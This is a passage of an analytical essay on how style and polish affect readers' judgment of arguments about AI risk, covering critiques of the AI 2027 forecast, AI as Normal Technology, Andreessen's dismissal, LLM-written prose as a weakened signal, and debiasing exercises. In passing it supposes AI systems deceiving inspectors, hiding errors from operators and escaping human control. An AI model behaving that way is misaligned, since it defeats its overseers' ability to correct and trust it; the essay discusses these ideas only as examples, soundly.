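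| Horizon at the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10 percent less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

On the superexponential curve, making today's AI 60 billion times worse delays the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by only eight months. titotal also fitted two three-parameter curves to the past data. Both fitted closely, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a few months.

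AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends the shape of the curve. It argues first that an AI that can do everything people can do has no longest task, so the horizon must become infinite if such a system ever arrives. It also argues that anyone who starts the curve from a lower horizon should use a longer initial doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the systems already are. The second argument answers the nanosecond example. The first supports some curve that reaches infinity, but it gives little reason to think that the steepening has already begun or that each doubling takes exactly 10 percent less time. The team agreed that its reasoning on this was underdeveloped when it published.

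The team also admitted to errors. The model included a multiplier for how much AI speeds up research, and when titotal ran the model backwards, the multiplier for 2022 was about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools were slowing research down. The cause was a bug that had AI making research 3.06 times as fast halfway to a superhuman coder, instead of the 1.87 times Lifland had intended. Fixing it would have delayed the median date by about nine months. Fixing everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved this method's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 percent. The team paid each critic $500.

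A graph on the website showed a curve rising through the past data towards the superhuman coder, but the curve had not come from the model and contained a separate bug. Alexander and Kokotajlo had both shared versions of the graph as new data came in. The team apologised, and argued that the model's own central curve would have made the new data look like stronger evidence for short timelines.

titotal thinks that the combination of a compelling story and "seemingly-rigorous research" may explain why *AI 2027* spread. The team replied that the front page said only that the scenario was "informed by" trend extrapolation and other evidence. It has since added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Lifland's account of how they worked supports part of the complaint. They did most of the timelines forecast late, when moving the story by a year would have meant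 a great deal of rewriting, so the forecast mainly explained their reasoning. A reader who assumed that the model had produced the date had the order wrong.

In the discussion under *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a contributor to *AI 2027* says that the project was close to the best of any accessible media at trying to be compelling only if its claims are true. This in effect denies the third condition. The claim is hard to accept for the story, because the corrections moved the model's median by 27 months and the story was just as gripping afterwards. It is more plausible for the project as a whole, because the team published its code and offered to pay for criticism, which is how titotal found the mistakes, but few readers of the story would have opened the code.

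The critique also uses stylistic devices. titotal invites readers to guess the time horizon the curve predicts for 2030, then reveals that the formula gives "-2542 - 11372i", a complex number. The joke makes the model look ridiculous, but titotal soon concedes that a curve can be a fair approximation for a few years even if it eventually breaks down. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of the critique but argues that a flawed model can still be useful for making decisions.

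### How the 2025 predictions turned out

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the first months of the AI 2027 story with what had happened. It estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and that most of the other predictions were on pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion around October, whereas a company in the story reached that figure in June. The best score on a test of fixing software was 74.5 percent by the middle of the year, against a predicted 85 percent.

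The team graded its own predictions, and the result depends on how they are averaged. The team averaged within categories first because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve graphed on the website, so the forecast looks like a success or a failure depending on which curve a reader remembers.

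If progress continued at 65 percent of the predicted pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so it put the move between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo later pushed back his median forecast for artificial general intelligence from 2028 to about 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought forward his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the team's timelines slightly earlier again.

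This grading doesn't test the later premises, about unintended goals and the loss of control. But putting dates in a story does have an advantage, because a vague warning that AI will soon be very powerful could not have been given a score like 65 percent.

### A reassuring comparison

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month. They expect AI to change the economy a great deal, but slowly and under human control. Their case needs roughly these premises:

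1. A new method changes the world only after people have turned it into products, adopted them and reorganised their work around them.
2. Those steps take decades, especially where mistakes are costly.
3. People will therefore have time to notice problems and correct them.
4. People can keep control of a system more capable than themselves by limiting what it has the power to do.

Their main devices are the word "normal" and the comparison with electricity and the internet. The comparison is evidence for the second premise, that AI will spread slowly. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Without such cases, the second premise would lose much of its support, and the first would lose less. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the paper, Narayanan points to a big gap between models and products and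 notes that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful.

The comparison with electricity gives almost no support to the fourth premise. Electricity can kill people, but it can't deceive inspectors, and the two sides disagree about whether AI systems might do something like that. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) makes a related objection, that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor also give separate arguments for the premise, which readers have to judge on their own merits. One is that engineers already have many ways to limit and monitor machines they can't fully predict.

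The word "normal" can also mislead readers. Narayanan and Kapoor use it for any technology that people can adapt to and control, including ones that transform society. In the discussion under *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a commenter objects that it makes people think of smartphones, apps and autocorrect. A reader could accept Narayanan and Kapoor's claim and come away with the more comforting belief that AI will be like those products. The two know that people misread the essay, because they have published a guide to common points of confusion about it in their newsletter, which they renamed AI as Normal Technology.

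According to the same discussion, Narayanan made his position easier to test by telling an interviewer that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

The two forecasts from April 2025 are easier to compare when stated plainly, as they are in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article by the two teams in Asterisk. There, the *AI 2027* team expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, with progress accelerating once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual improvement from year to year, as with earlier innovations. Without the bioweapon scenario and the electric motor comparison, much of the disagreement is about whether automated research would speed everything else up.

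### "It is just mathematics"

Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) is an older and much blunter dismissal. Most of it describes benefits, such as a patient AI tutor for every child. On the risk that AI will kill everyone, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI is mathematics and computer code that people build, own and control.
2. Mathematics and code are not alive and don't want anything.
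3. Only something that is alive and wants things could decide to kill people.

He concludes that AI will not decide to kill people. He relies mainly on a slogan backed by a joke, that AI will no more come to life than a toaster will.

The claim that AI is mathematics is a reductive explanation, and it is true, since a language model multiplies large tables of numbers. But every other modern AI system does this too, whether it is harmless or dangerous, so the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change a reader's estimate of the danger.

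A chess program is also just arithmetic, isn't alive and, on most accounts, doesn't want to win, but it will still beat Andreessen. If someone connected a similar program to weapons and gave it a badly chosen objective, its lack of desires wouldn't make anyone safer. The third premise fails for the same reason. People can lose to a system that reliably selects actions leading to some result, whether or not they call that wanting. Andreessen also can't assume the part of the first premise that matters, that people control AI, because that is what people who warn about AI risk dispute.

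The slogan is a good reply to a different argument, that AI will wake up and start to hate people. Matrix multiplication gives no reason to expect that. Andreessen is also right that AI systems have not been through the struggle for survival that shaped animals, so a reader shouldn't assume they have an animal's fears and ambitions.

A mathematical description can also show the limits of what a system can do, if somebody derives them. A typical language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each word it produces, so some problems are too long for it to solve in a single step, although it can get further by writing out intermediate steps. Such an argument could support a dismissal. Someone who says only "It is just mathematics" skips the derivation, and may not even persuade many readers, given the failed replications of the reductive allure effect.

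Andreessen's imagery has changed with his purpose. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published four months later, he called AI a way of "making sand think". He also argued that slowing AI down would cost lives, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved was a form of murder. Computer chips are made largely of silicon, which comes from sand, so this description is about as accurate as the one about mathematics. The mathematics description makes AI sound trivial and the sand description makes it sound miraculous, but neither helps a reader estimate the risk. The argument about lives lost to delay has the same structure as a warning about AI, and it too depends on premises about what AI will do.

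### Whether the devices persuade anyone

All four texts meet the first condition, but there is little evidence on the second. According to titotal, the *AI 2027* team reported almost a million visitors within weeks, and titotal has seen people base life decisions on the forecast. Lifland thinks many readers moved in the right direction, towards thinking advanced AI could come quickly. But visitors may have arrived already worried, and those who changed their minds may have responded to the reasons. Hou and colleagues' experiment on human-like wording can't settle the matter either, because it used neutral articles about how AI works.

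Researchers could test this directly by writing a plain and a vivid version of the same argument about AI and measuring people's confidence in the conclusion before and after they read it. To test the third condition, they would also need plain and vivid versions of a seriously flawed argument. If vividness raised confidence in the flawed argument as much as in the good one, all three conditions would hold.

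*AI 2027* could supply some of the material. Alexander rewrote several of his teammates' drafts, so both plain and engaging versions of much the same content should exist. The researchers would have to check that he had changed only the style.

Until someone runs such a test, a critic can fairly say that these texts contain devices that might sway readers regardless of the argument. The evidence is not enough to show that any of the four exploits its readers.

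### Writing to be heard

Lifland defends scenarios by saying they feel more pressing and real than abstract arguments, and that people are more likely to read them to the end. He also says that a concrete story gives readers something definite to disagree with. The team compares the exercise to war games in which the US military plays out an invasion of Taiwan.

The defence is good but limited, and Andreessen could use it too, since his toaster comparison is easier to remember than a theory of agency. It justifies getting readers' attention, but the writer still has to give them reasons. By Lifland's account, the hope of drawing out better disagreement was only partly met. Some people wrote thoughtful criticism, but he was disappointed by how little high-quality work built on the scenario.

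Some readers make the opposite mistake and hold good writing against an argument. Suppose a reader would have given a conclusion a 20 percent probability after reading the plain premises, but a gripping story raised her estimate to 30 percent. When she notices this, she should go back to 20 percent. If she drops to 5 percent because she feels manipulated, she is still basing her estimate partly on style. Good writers can be right, and people who sincerely expect a catastrophe, or think that a panic will delay cures for diseases, have good reason to write as well as they can.

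There is one good reason to be suspicious of polished essays. People mostly read famous essays, and an essay can become famous because it is well written or because its argument is strong. Suppose there are 400 essays, 100 of each kind in the table, and some of each kind become famous.

| Kind of essay | Written | Famous |
|---|---|---|
| Polished and sound | 100 | 40 |
| Polished and unsound | 100 | 30 |
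| Plain and sound | 100 | 20 |
| Plain and unsound | 100 | 2 |

Among the famous essays, 91 percent of the plain ones (20 of 22) are sound, compared with 57 percent of the polished ones (40 of 70). A reader who knows only famous essays would correctly notice that the plain ones are more reliable, because a plain essay rarely becomes famous without a good argument. With these invented numbers, she should trust a famous polished essay less than a famous plain one, but slightly more than an essay picked at random from the 400, half of which are sound.

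When a reader finds that an argument is unsound, she learns only that this argument gives her no reason to believe its conclusion. Showing that code can be dangerous without being alive refutes Andreessen's argument, but AI may still be safe. Likewise, the bugs in the timelines model don't settle whether AI will escape human control.

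## What polished prose signals once language models can write it

Readers who can't check an argument have had some reason to give a polished essay more credit, because writing one used to take skill and time. Language models can now do much of that work for anyone.

### Why a signal has to cost some people more

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how employers can learn something from a qualification even if it teaches nothing useful. Suppose employers will pay $40,000 more, over several years, to a worker they believe is capable, but can't tell who is. Earning a certificate costs a capable worker $20,000 in fees and effort, and a less capable one $60,000 because he has to study much longer. The capable worker gains $20,000 by earning it and the other would lose $20,000, so only capable workers earn it, and employers are right to pay extra for it.

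Now suppose a new study aid cuts the cost to $1,000 for everybody. All the workers earn the certificate, so it no longer distinguishes them. If it cost everybody $60,000, nobody would earn it. A *costly signal* is therefore informative because it is harder to produce for people who lack the quality it indicates, not just because it is expensive.

Careful prose could be evidence of a good argument for two reasons. People with more education usually write more easily, and they may also know more about the subject. Writing can also improve the argument, since an author who tries to spell out a step may find that she can't. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes writing as evidence about the author from writing as an activity that develops her thinking. The signal was never reliable, because a skilled propagandist could always write well.

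A language model can polish an unsound argument about as easily as a sound one. In the earlier example, 80 percent of sound arguments and 40 percent of unsound ones were polished, so polish had a likelihood ratio of 2 and raised a reader's confidence that an argument was sound from 50 to 67 percent. If the shares are now 95 and 90 percent, the ratio falls to about 1.06, and polish should raise her confidence only to about 51 percent. If she keeps using the old ratio, she will be about 15 points too confident in every polished essay, which is nearly every essay she reads.

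A reader has to lower her estimate even for essays that people wrote without AI. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour point out that the mere availability of AI can weaken a text as evidence, because the reader can't tell which authors used it.

Making essays easier to write may also change the share that are sound. If it doubles the number of unsound essays and leaves the number of sound ones unchanged, that share falls from a half to a third. A polished essay then has about a 35 percent chance of being sound.

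### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

The most direct evidence that language models weaken writing as a signal comes from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where freelancers apply with a short proposal and a price. The jobs attracted 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely it addressed the job. They also marked down proposals that workers had copied from their other applications.

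Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, workers who spent longer on a proposal tended to get higher scores for it. Hired workers with higher-scoring proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers also favoured high-scoring proposals. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, raising the score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67.

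In applications from late March 2024 onwards, the same improvement was worth $14.85. By then the website had its own AI writing tool. Proposals written with it averaged a score of 11.88, compared with 5.16 for pre-ChatGPT proposals. Workers who spent longer using the tool got lower scores.

The scores also stopped predicting five-star ratings. Employers still gave some weight to tailored proposals, so some may have been relying on the earlier link between tailoring and good ratings. This is uncertain, because only hired workers have ratings, and the later analysis covered just 1,659 of them.

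Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19 percent less often than before, and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. It uses preferences estimated from the years before ChatGPT and removes the signal completely, so it measures how much employers had relied on proposals, not what has happened since.

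### Scientific papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online, often before peer review. They built a detector by comparing abstracts from before 2023 with versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten, and used it to flag later abstracts that a model had probably helped to write. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length. As a rough sign of quality, they checked whether each preprint from 2023 onwards had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

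More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers the detector didn't flag, but a lower chance among those it did. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference.

Complex prose is nearly the opposite of easy-to-read prose, so the study doesn't test every kind of polish. It also can't show that using a model makes papers worse. The detector probably misses papers whose authors heavily edited the model's text, so the flagged papers may come disproportionately from authors who took less care.

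In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) analysed submissions to the journal *Organization Science*, including rejected papers, and used a commercial detector to score each abstract for AI writing. Submissions rose by 42 percent from the two years around ChatGPT's release to the next two. The table covers papers submitted after the release. Its last column, calculated from the study's counts, gives the likelihood ratio of each score, which is how common the score is among papers that editors invited authors to revise, divided by how common it is among the rest.

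| AI score of abstract | Papers | Rejected without review | Invited to revise | Readability (standard deviations) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 0.04 | 1.2 |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | −0.33 | 1.3 |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | −0.61 | 0.5 |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | −1.27 | 0.3 |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be chance, so light use of AI did authors no detectable harm. Heavy use was a bad sign, and it also made abstracts harder to read. The invented figures of 95 and 90 percent may therefore overstate how much polish authors get from a model.

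Gartenberg and colleagues found that papers with more AI writing fared worse with editors even after adjusting for readability, so clumsy prose may not fully explain the result. When they compared papers by the same author, the link between AI use and editors' decisions was no longer significant. One explanation is that authors who relied heavily on AI tended to submit weaker papers anyway. Editors can also invite revisions of unsound papers, so their decisions are an imperfect measure of quality.

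Both studies include text from older models. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026), a study of students writing in English as a foreign language, found that more advanced models improved the content and organisation of essays as well as the grammar. It warns that this can mask a writer's ability. If the finding holds for essays on AI risk, clear organisation will become a weaker cue too.

### Rules for machine-written arguments

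The forum LessWrong used to ask authors to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted text and to avoid typical AI-assistant style. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* sets out stricter rules. Authors must put text that a model wrote or substantially revised in labelled blocks, even if a person edited it afterwards. They don't have to label text if a model only lightly edited it or helped with the research. The site automatically rejects posts whose unlabelled text scores too high on an AI detector.

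The policy treats a post as testimony about what its author believes, and it doesn't assume that machine-written claims are false. If a reader asks why an author is so confident of a claim, the author may have to admit that a model wrote the sentence and that she isn't confident of it.

The AI researcher Neel Nanda objected that, as he read the rules, he would have had to label several of his popular posts as machine-written. He often dictates a draft, has a model rewrite it in his style and then edits the result. Moderators replied that those posts were fine and would not have triggered the detector. The detector can identify typical machine prose, but not whether an author believes what she has posted. A weak argument could also pass if a good editor had worked on it.

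*Fighting Fire with Fire* reports that several journals and publishers restrict reviewers' use of AI because of concerns about confidentiality, accountability and accuracy. It notes that some reviewers already use such tools without oversight, and argues for bringing AI into peer review openly.

Gartenberg and colleagues doubt that bans or disclosure will be enough, because they consider bans unrealistic and disclosure does not reduce the number of papers. They want universities to change what they reward. Submissions with AI writing increased most among business schools whose output had grown most after a ranking based on publication counts began in 2005. In Spence's terms, a larger reward for seeming good leads more people who aren't good to send the signal, especially once it is easy to produce.

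### Who gains when polish stops counting

Readers may have lost less than the invented numbers suggest, because polish may never have been a strong signal. Galdin and Silbert also scored proposals on general qualities such as grammar and professional tone. Even before ChatGPT, employers were not detectably willing to pay more for these qualities. If polish had a ratio of 1.2 rather than 2, it used to raise a reader's confidence only from 50 to 55 percent, so a fall to 51 percent makes little difference.

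Judging essays by their polish also penalised people who reason well but write English badly. In the original example, the reader was 25 percent confident in an unpolished essay, even if its argument was sound. If its author can now polish it with a model, the reader will be 51 percent confident. Good writers with sound arguments are worse off, because the reader's confidence in their essays drops from 67 to 51 percent.

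Some evidence suggests that non-native writers benefit from language models. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43 to 89 percent more preprints after they began using the models, depending on the archive. The estimated increase was 24 to 46 percent for researchers with names classed as Caucasian at institutions in English-speaking countries.

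At *Organization Science*, editors rejected papers without review about 32 percentage points more often when all the authors worked in countries where English is not the main language. Using AI did not measurably narrow this gap, perhaps because much of the gap had nothing to do with language.

A model can also change an author's meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise essays that people had written in 2021. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models significantly altered the meaning. Authors with weak English may be the least able to notice such changes.

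Readers shouldn't dismiss an essay just because a model helped write it. In a discussion of LessWrong's earlier rules, *policy for llm writing on lesswrong*, a commenter argued that a fully AI-generated post should be welcome if it passes every quality check. Someone replied that people who can't write well usually can't judge writing well either, and that the machine-written posts people actually submit are much worse on average. The poor average gives moderators a good reason not to read every such post closely, but it doesn't justify rejecting an argument that somebody has checked and found sound.

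Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour use the example of the millions of automated comments that the US Federal Communications Commission received in 2017 during a consultation on internet regulation. A good point in an automated comment was as useful to the agency as the same point from a person, but the automated comments were no evidence that citizens cared enough to write. Similarly, readers who can check an essay's argument don't need to know who wrote it, but those who can't now have less evidence to judge it by.

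### Signals that are harder to fake

When one signal fails, people may rely more on others that aren't much better. In Galdin and Silbert's study, employers valued a one standard deviation increase in a worker's reputation score at $27.96 before ChatGPT and $46.24 in 2024. Yet workers' visible characteristics, including reputation, explained only about 3 percent of the variation in the ability that their proposals had signalled. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that journal editors may fall back on authors' pedigree and institutions, which would hurt many of the outsiders whom language models had helped.

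A better signal than polished prose would be harder to produce for an author with an unsound argument than for one with a sound argument, even when everyone has the same language model. Checkable predictions can meet this condition, but only if the reader sees every prediction the author made. For example, a model can produce all 32 possible sets of answers to five yes-or-no questions. If someone posts each set from a different account, one account is certain to get all five right.

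The predictions must also follow from the argument and differ from those of rival arguments. An event doesn't support the argument if it would be just as likely even if the argument were unsound. As models get better at forecasting, an author could also attach a model's accurate forecasts to an argument that wasn't used to produce them.

A list of corrections is easy to fake if it consists of misspelt names and wrong dates. Authors find it harder to make corrections that weaken their conclusions, particularly when their case depends on the mistake. The *AI 2027* team made such corrections when it accepted changes that moved its model's median by more than two years. A lack of corrections is harder to interpret, because the author may have made few mistakes or not admitted them.

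Detailed replies to critics used to take time and knowledge, but models can now supply the detail. Abdulhai and colleagues report that 21 percent of the peer reviews at a recent leading AI conference were AI-generated, so a long technical response no longer shows that a person has thought about the objection. A public statement from a knowledgeable critic that the reply answers her objection is more informative. The critic needs a reputation of her own, because an author could invent an unknown critic and generate her concession with a model.

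Answering unexpected questions in person is also harder to delegate to a model. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour suggest that oral exams could restore the evidence of understanding that student essays used to provide, though students would lose the practice of constructing an argument in writing. In the two hiring experiments in *Better Together* (2025), candidates shortlisted through AI-run interviews passed the final interview at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than candidates shortlisted by résumé. However, early-career technical hiring is very different from forecasting. An essayist who answers well shows that he understands his argument, but the argument may still be unsound. In a video call, a model could also be supplying his answers.

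Models may also make papers easier to check. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that specialised AI reviewers could verify claims and flag inconsistent methods. If these reviewers worked well, publishing data and code would become a stronger signal, because an author with faulty results would run a greater risk of exposure. Readers could use such tools to check the technical claims in an essay about AI risk, but the tools would help less with its forecasts about systems that nobody has built.

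## What readers can do to correct for style

Readers who can no longer rely on polish as a sign of a good argument can still try to reduce its influence on their judgment. Psychologists call this *debiasing*. Several of the methods they have tested require only a few minutes and something to write with.

### Answering a question or writing an explanation

Jargon seems to make circular explanations satisfying because readers assume that the unknown term fills the gap in the explanation. Cruz and Lombrozo therefore tested whether exposing the gap would remove the effect.

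In the first experiment, 1,026 people rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds answering a question about it, and then rated it again. Half read circular explanations and half read complete ones. Only the complete explanations contained the answer. For the claim that scented candles cause bladder cancer, for instance, the question was how dangerous chemicals change cell replication. In the second experiment, 512 people read and rated four circular explanations, two of them with jargon, then explained each phenomenon in their own words and rated the original explanations again.

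The table gives the average satisfaction ratings on a seven-point scale, calculated from the fitted models.

| Task between ratings | Explanation | Plain, before | Plain, after | Jargon, before | Jargon, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | Circular | 2.86 | 3.05 | 3.82 | 3.59 |
| Answer a question | Complete | 4.29 | 4.24 | 4.50 | 4.29 |
| Write an explanation | Circular | 2.83 | 2.96 | 3.91 | 3.50 |

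Both tasks reduced the extra satisfaction that jargon gave circular explanations from about one point to about half a point. Writing an explanation lowered the ratings of circular explanations with jargon by 0.42 points, but it raised the ratings of plain circular ones by 0.13. Ratings of the plain ones should not have risen, since a circular explanation doesn't improve when the reader writes her own. People may have worked out part of the missing mechanism while writing and then found the original less empty.

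The question didn't generally make people better at telling complete explanations from circular ones. When both contained jargon, the gap between their ratings was 0.68 points before the question and 0.70 after it. When neither did, the gap shrank from 1.43 to 1.19. (Different people rated the two kinds of explanation, so these comparisons are rough.) The question did help when only the circular explanation contained jargon, increasing the gap from 0.47 to 0.65. This case is the most worrying for readers, because the jargon favours the worse explanation.

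In the second experiment, people also predicted how someone else would rate their explanations. Before writing, they expected to score about 0.8 points higher on topics where they had read jargon, but after writing they expected to score only about 0.2 points higher. Among the 374 people who had made a proper attempt without copying from the internet or a chatbot, Cruz and Lombrozo found that only 22.3 percent of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any. The instructions had asked people to use their own words, so some may have left the terms out on purpose.

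Another 421 people rated these explanations. Those that kept the jargon scored 0.92 points higher than those written after a plain text, while those that lost it scored 0.14 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. People who lost the jargon could not predict how their explanations would be rated before writing them (a correlation of 0.06) and could predict it slightly afterwards (0.16), though the analysis of these correlations was exploratory. Cruz and Lombrozo had expected people to overestimate their explanations after reading jargon, but people underestimated them. The raters were laypeople who may have liked the jargon for the same reason the writers did, so their ratings don't show which explanations were correct.

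### Considering the opposite

Explaining how something could happen makes it seem more likely. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe a 1977 experiment in which people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but they still thought it more likely than people who had not explained it did. An essay that takes its reader step by step through an AI's escape could have a similar effect, and so could one that explains how companies will keep AI under control.

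The usual remedy is to *consider the opposite*, which means asking why one's view might be wrong or how one would judge the same evidence if it pointed the other way. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested this in one experiment on how people assess new evidence about social issues and another on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They told some people to consider the opposite and gave others materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Considering the opposite corrected people's judgments more than being told to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

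In Hirt and Markman's first two experiments, explaining any second outcome, not just the opposite one, made people's judgments less biased, apparently because it led them to think of further outcomes. A third experiment showed that it also mattered how plausible people found the alternative. So a reader of the essay predicting that AI will escape human control could explain how a serious accident might happen and people might contain it, without having to argue that AI will be harmless.

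Later tests of considering the opposite have had mixed results:

- In a Registered Report, it did not significantly reduce people's tendency to judge evidence by whether it suits their views, which is close to what Lord and colleagues had studied. There was also little evidence that it made people less inclined to choose information they agree with.
- In an experiment with 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom, it weakened *anchoring*, the pull that an irrelevant number exerts on an estimate.
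- In an online experiment, people explained why taking notes by hand might improve test scores. Those who then explained the benefits of laptops gave much the same estimates as a baseline group.

The exercise costs little, but a reader shouldn't assume that it has made her impartial.

### Why two objections may be better than ten

Listing many objections to an argument can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, had students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students learned who had won and then listed either two or ten ways the war could have turned out differently. The table shows how likely students thought the reported outcome was, or how likely they would have thought it was without knowing the result. In the first experiment, students rated the other outcome, so the table subtracts their ratings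 from 100 percent.

| Condition | Experiment 1 (56 students) | Experiment 2 (79 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Not told who won | 45% | 48% |
| Told, no list | not tested | 58% |
| Told, asked for two alternatives | 55% | 54% |
| Told, asked for ten alternatives | 76% | 68% |

Students who knew how the war ended showed hindsight bias, and trying to list ten alternative outcomes made it worse. On average they listed only 6.7 in the first experiment and 8.8 in the second. Sanna and colleagues concluded that students took the difficulty of the task as a sign that the war could have ended in few other ways. *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* reports the same result for long lists, and also that people who contracted their brow muscles while considering alternatives thought the known outcome more likely.

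Asking for two alternatives neither backfired nor clearly helped, since the difference between 54 and 58 percent was not significant. These experiments measured how predictable a past event seemed, not how confident people were in a forecast or an argument. If the backfiring effect also occurs with arguments, a newcomer who struggles to think of ten objections to an essay on AI risk may end up more convinced by it.

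A newcomer to a subject who struggles to think of objections to an argument would be wrong to conclude that the argument is strong, because objections are hard to think of when one knows little about the subject, however many there are. An experiment that Sanna and colleagues describe suggests that people can discount such difficulty when they know its cause. People who had to recall twelve occasions on which they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall six, but the pattern reversed when people could blame the difficulty on distracting background music. A newcomer can likewise remind herself that she is new to the subject, or she can get two objections from a knowledgeable critic, which will also be better than her own.

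### Whether warnings help

A warning about bias takes less effort than these exercises, but the evidence for warnings is weaker. In the 1984 experiments, telling people to be fair reduced bias less than having them consider the opposite. The Registered Report also found little evidence that teaching people about bias worked. Warning labels did not remove the advantage of easy texts either.

A warning about the source of repeated claims can fail because people forget which claims came from that source, as Begg's participants apparently did. Asking whether a claim is true when first reading it may help more, since repetition had little detectable effect on people who had done so. Readers could put a question mark beside each claim they can't check as they read.

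### Paraphrasing, with or without a language model

A reader who asks a language model to put an essay into plain words doesn't find out where she would have got stuck doing it herself. She may also become overconfident, as some people do after reading easy accounts of science.

A model's paraphrase can also change the argument. The models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested changed the meaning of essays. A summary can make a claim too general by dropping its limits. For example, an essay might report that 4 of 50 systems in one test hid an error from their operators. If the summary says that AI systems hide errors from their operators, the reader will judge a much broader claim than the essay made.

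A language model that paraphrases a circular argument may add the missing reason, because its training data included better versions of the argument. The reader then credits the essay with a reason that isn't in it, and may not notice the mistake.

A reader can avoid much of this by writing her own version first. She can then ask a model what she left out and have it quote the sentence in the essay that supports each addition. If she searches the essay and can't find the sentence, she should leave the addition out.

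### A procedure in five steps

Readers can combine these methods into a five-step procedure short enough to use on a real essay. The table gives the closest evidence for each step, but none of the experiments described here tested all five together.

| Step | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Restate the argument without technical terms. | Writing an explanation halved the appeal that jargon gave circular explanations. |
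| 2. List the premises. | This step rests on logic and not on the experiments described here. |
| 3. Ask for the missing step. | A follow-up question also cut jargon's appeal by nearly half, but people got no better at telling complete explanations from circular ones. |
| 4. Name two strong counterarguments. | Considering the opposite has had mixed results, and long lists backfired in studies of hindsight. |
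| 5. Rewrite the rival view equally well. | People who wrote the opposing case first still overrated how well they could argue for their own side. |

Explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely, so a reader who writes out only the rival view may talk herself into it. She should write out both views, at about the same length and with the same care.

### Two weak passages

The following invented passages reach opposite conclusions. The first is alarmed about AI:

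> Each new model is trained with more compute than the last, and capability scales with compute. Before long, a frontier system's optimisation pressure will exceed the corrective bandwidth of its operators, and from that point they will no longer control it.

The second is dismissive:

> Each new model has the same autoregressive architecture as the last and only predicts the next token. However large a system grows, its operators will be able to correct anything it can do, so they will always control it.

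In plain language, the alarmed writer says that models become more capable as companies use more computing power ("compute") to train them, and that operators will eventually be unable to correct what a model does, so they will not control it. The dismissive writer says that models still work by predicting the next word or part of a word (the next "token"), and that operators will always be able to correct what a model does, so they will control it.

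**Listing the premises.** The two arguments have the same structure.

| | Alarmed passage | Dismissive passage |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | More computing power makes models more capable. | Models work by predicting the next word. |
| Second premise | A capable enough model will do things its operators can't correct. | A model that predicts words will never do anything its operators can't correct. |
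| Third premise | Operators who can't correct a system don't control it. | Operators who can correct a system control it. |

The first premise in each column is roughly true, and the third is close to a definition, so the reader's confidence in each conclusion depends almost entirely on the second premise. Neither writer gives a reason for that premise. Instead, they use the impressive phrases "corrective bandwidth" and "corrective envelope", which both mean what the operators can correct.

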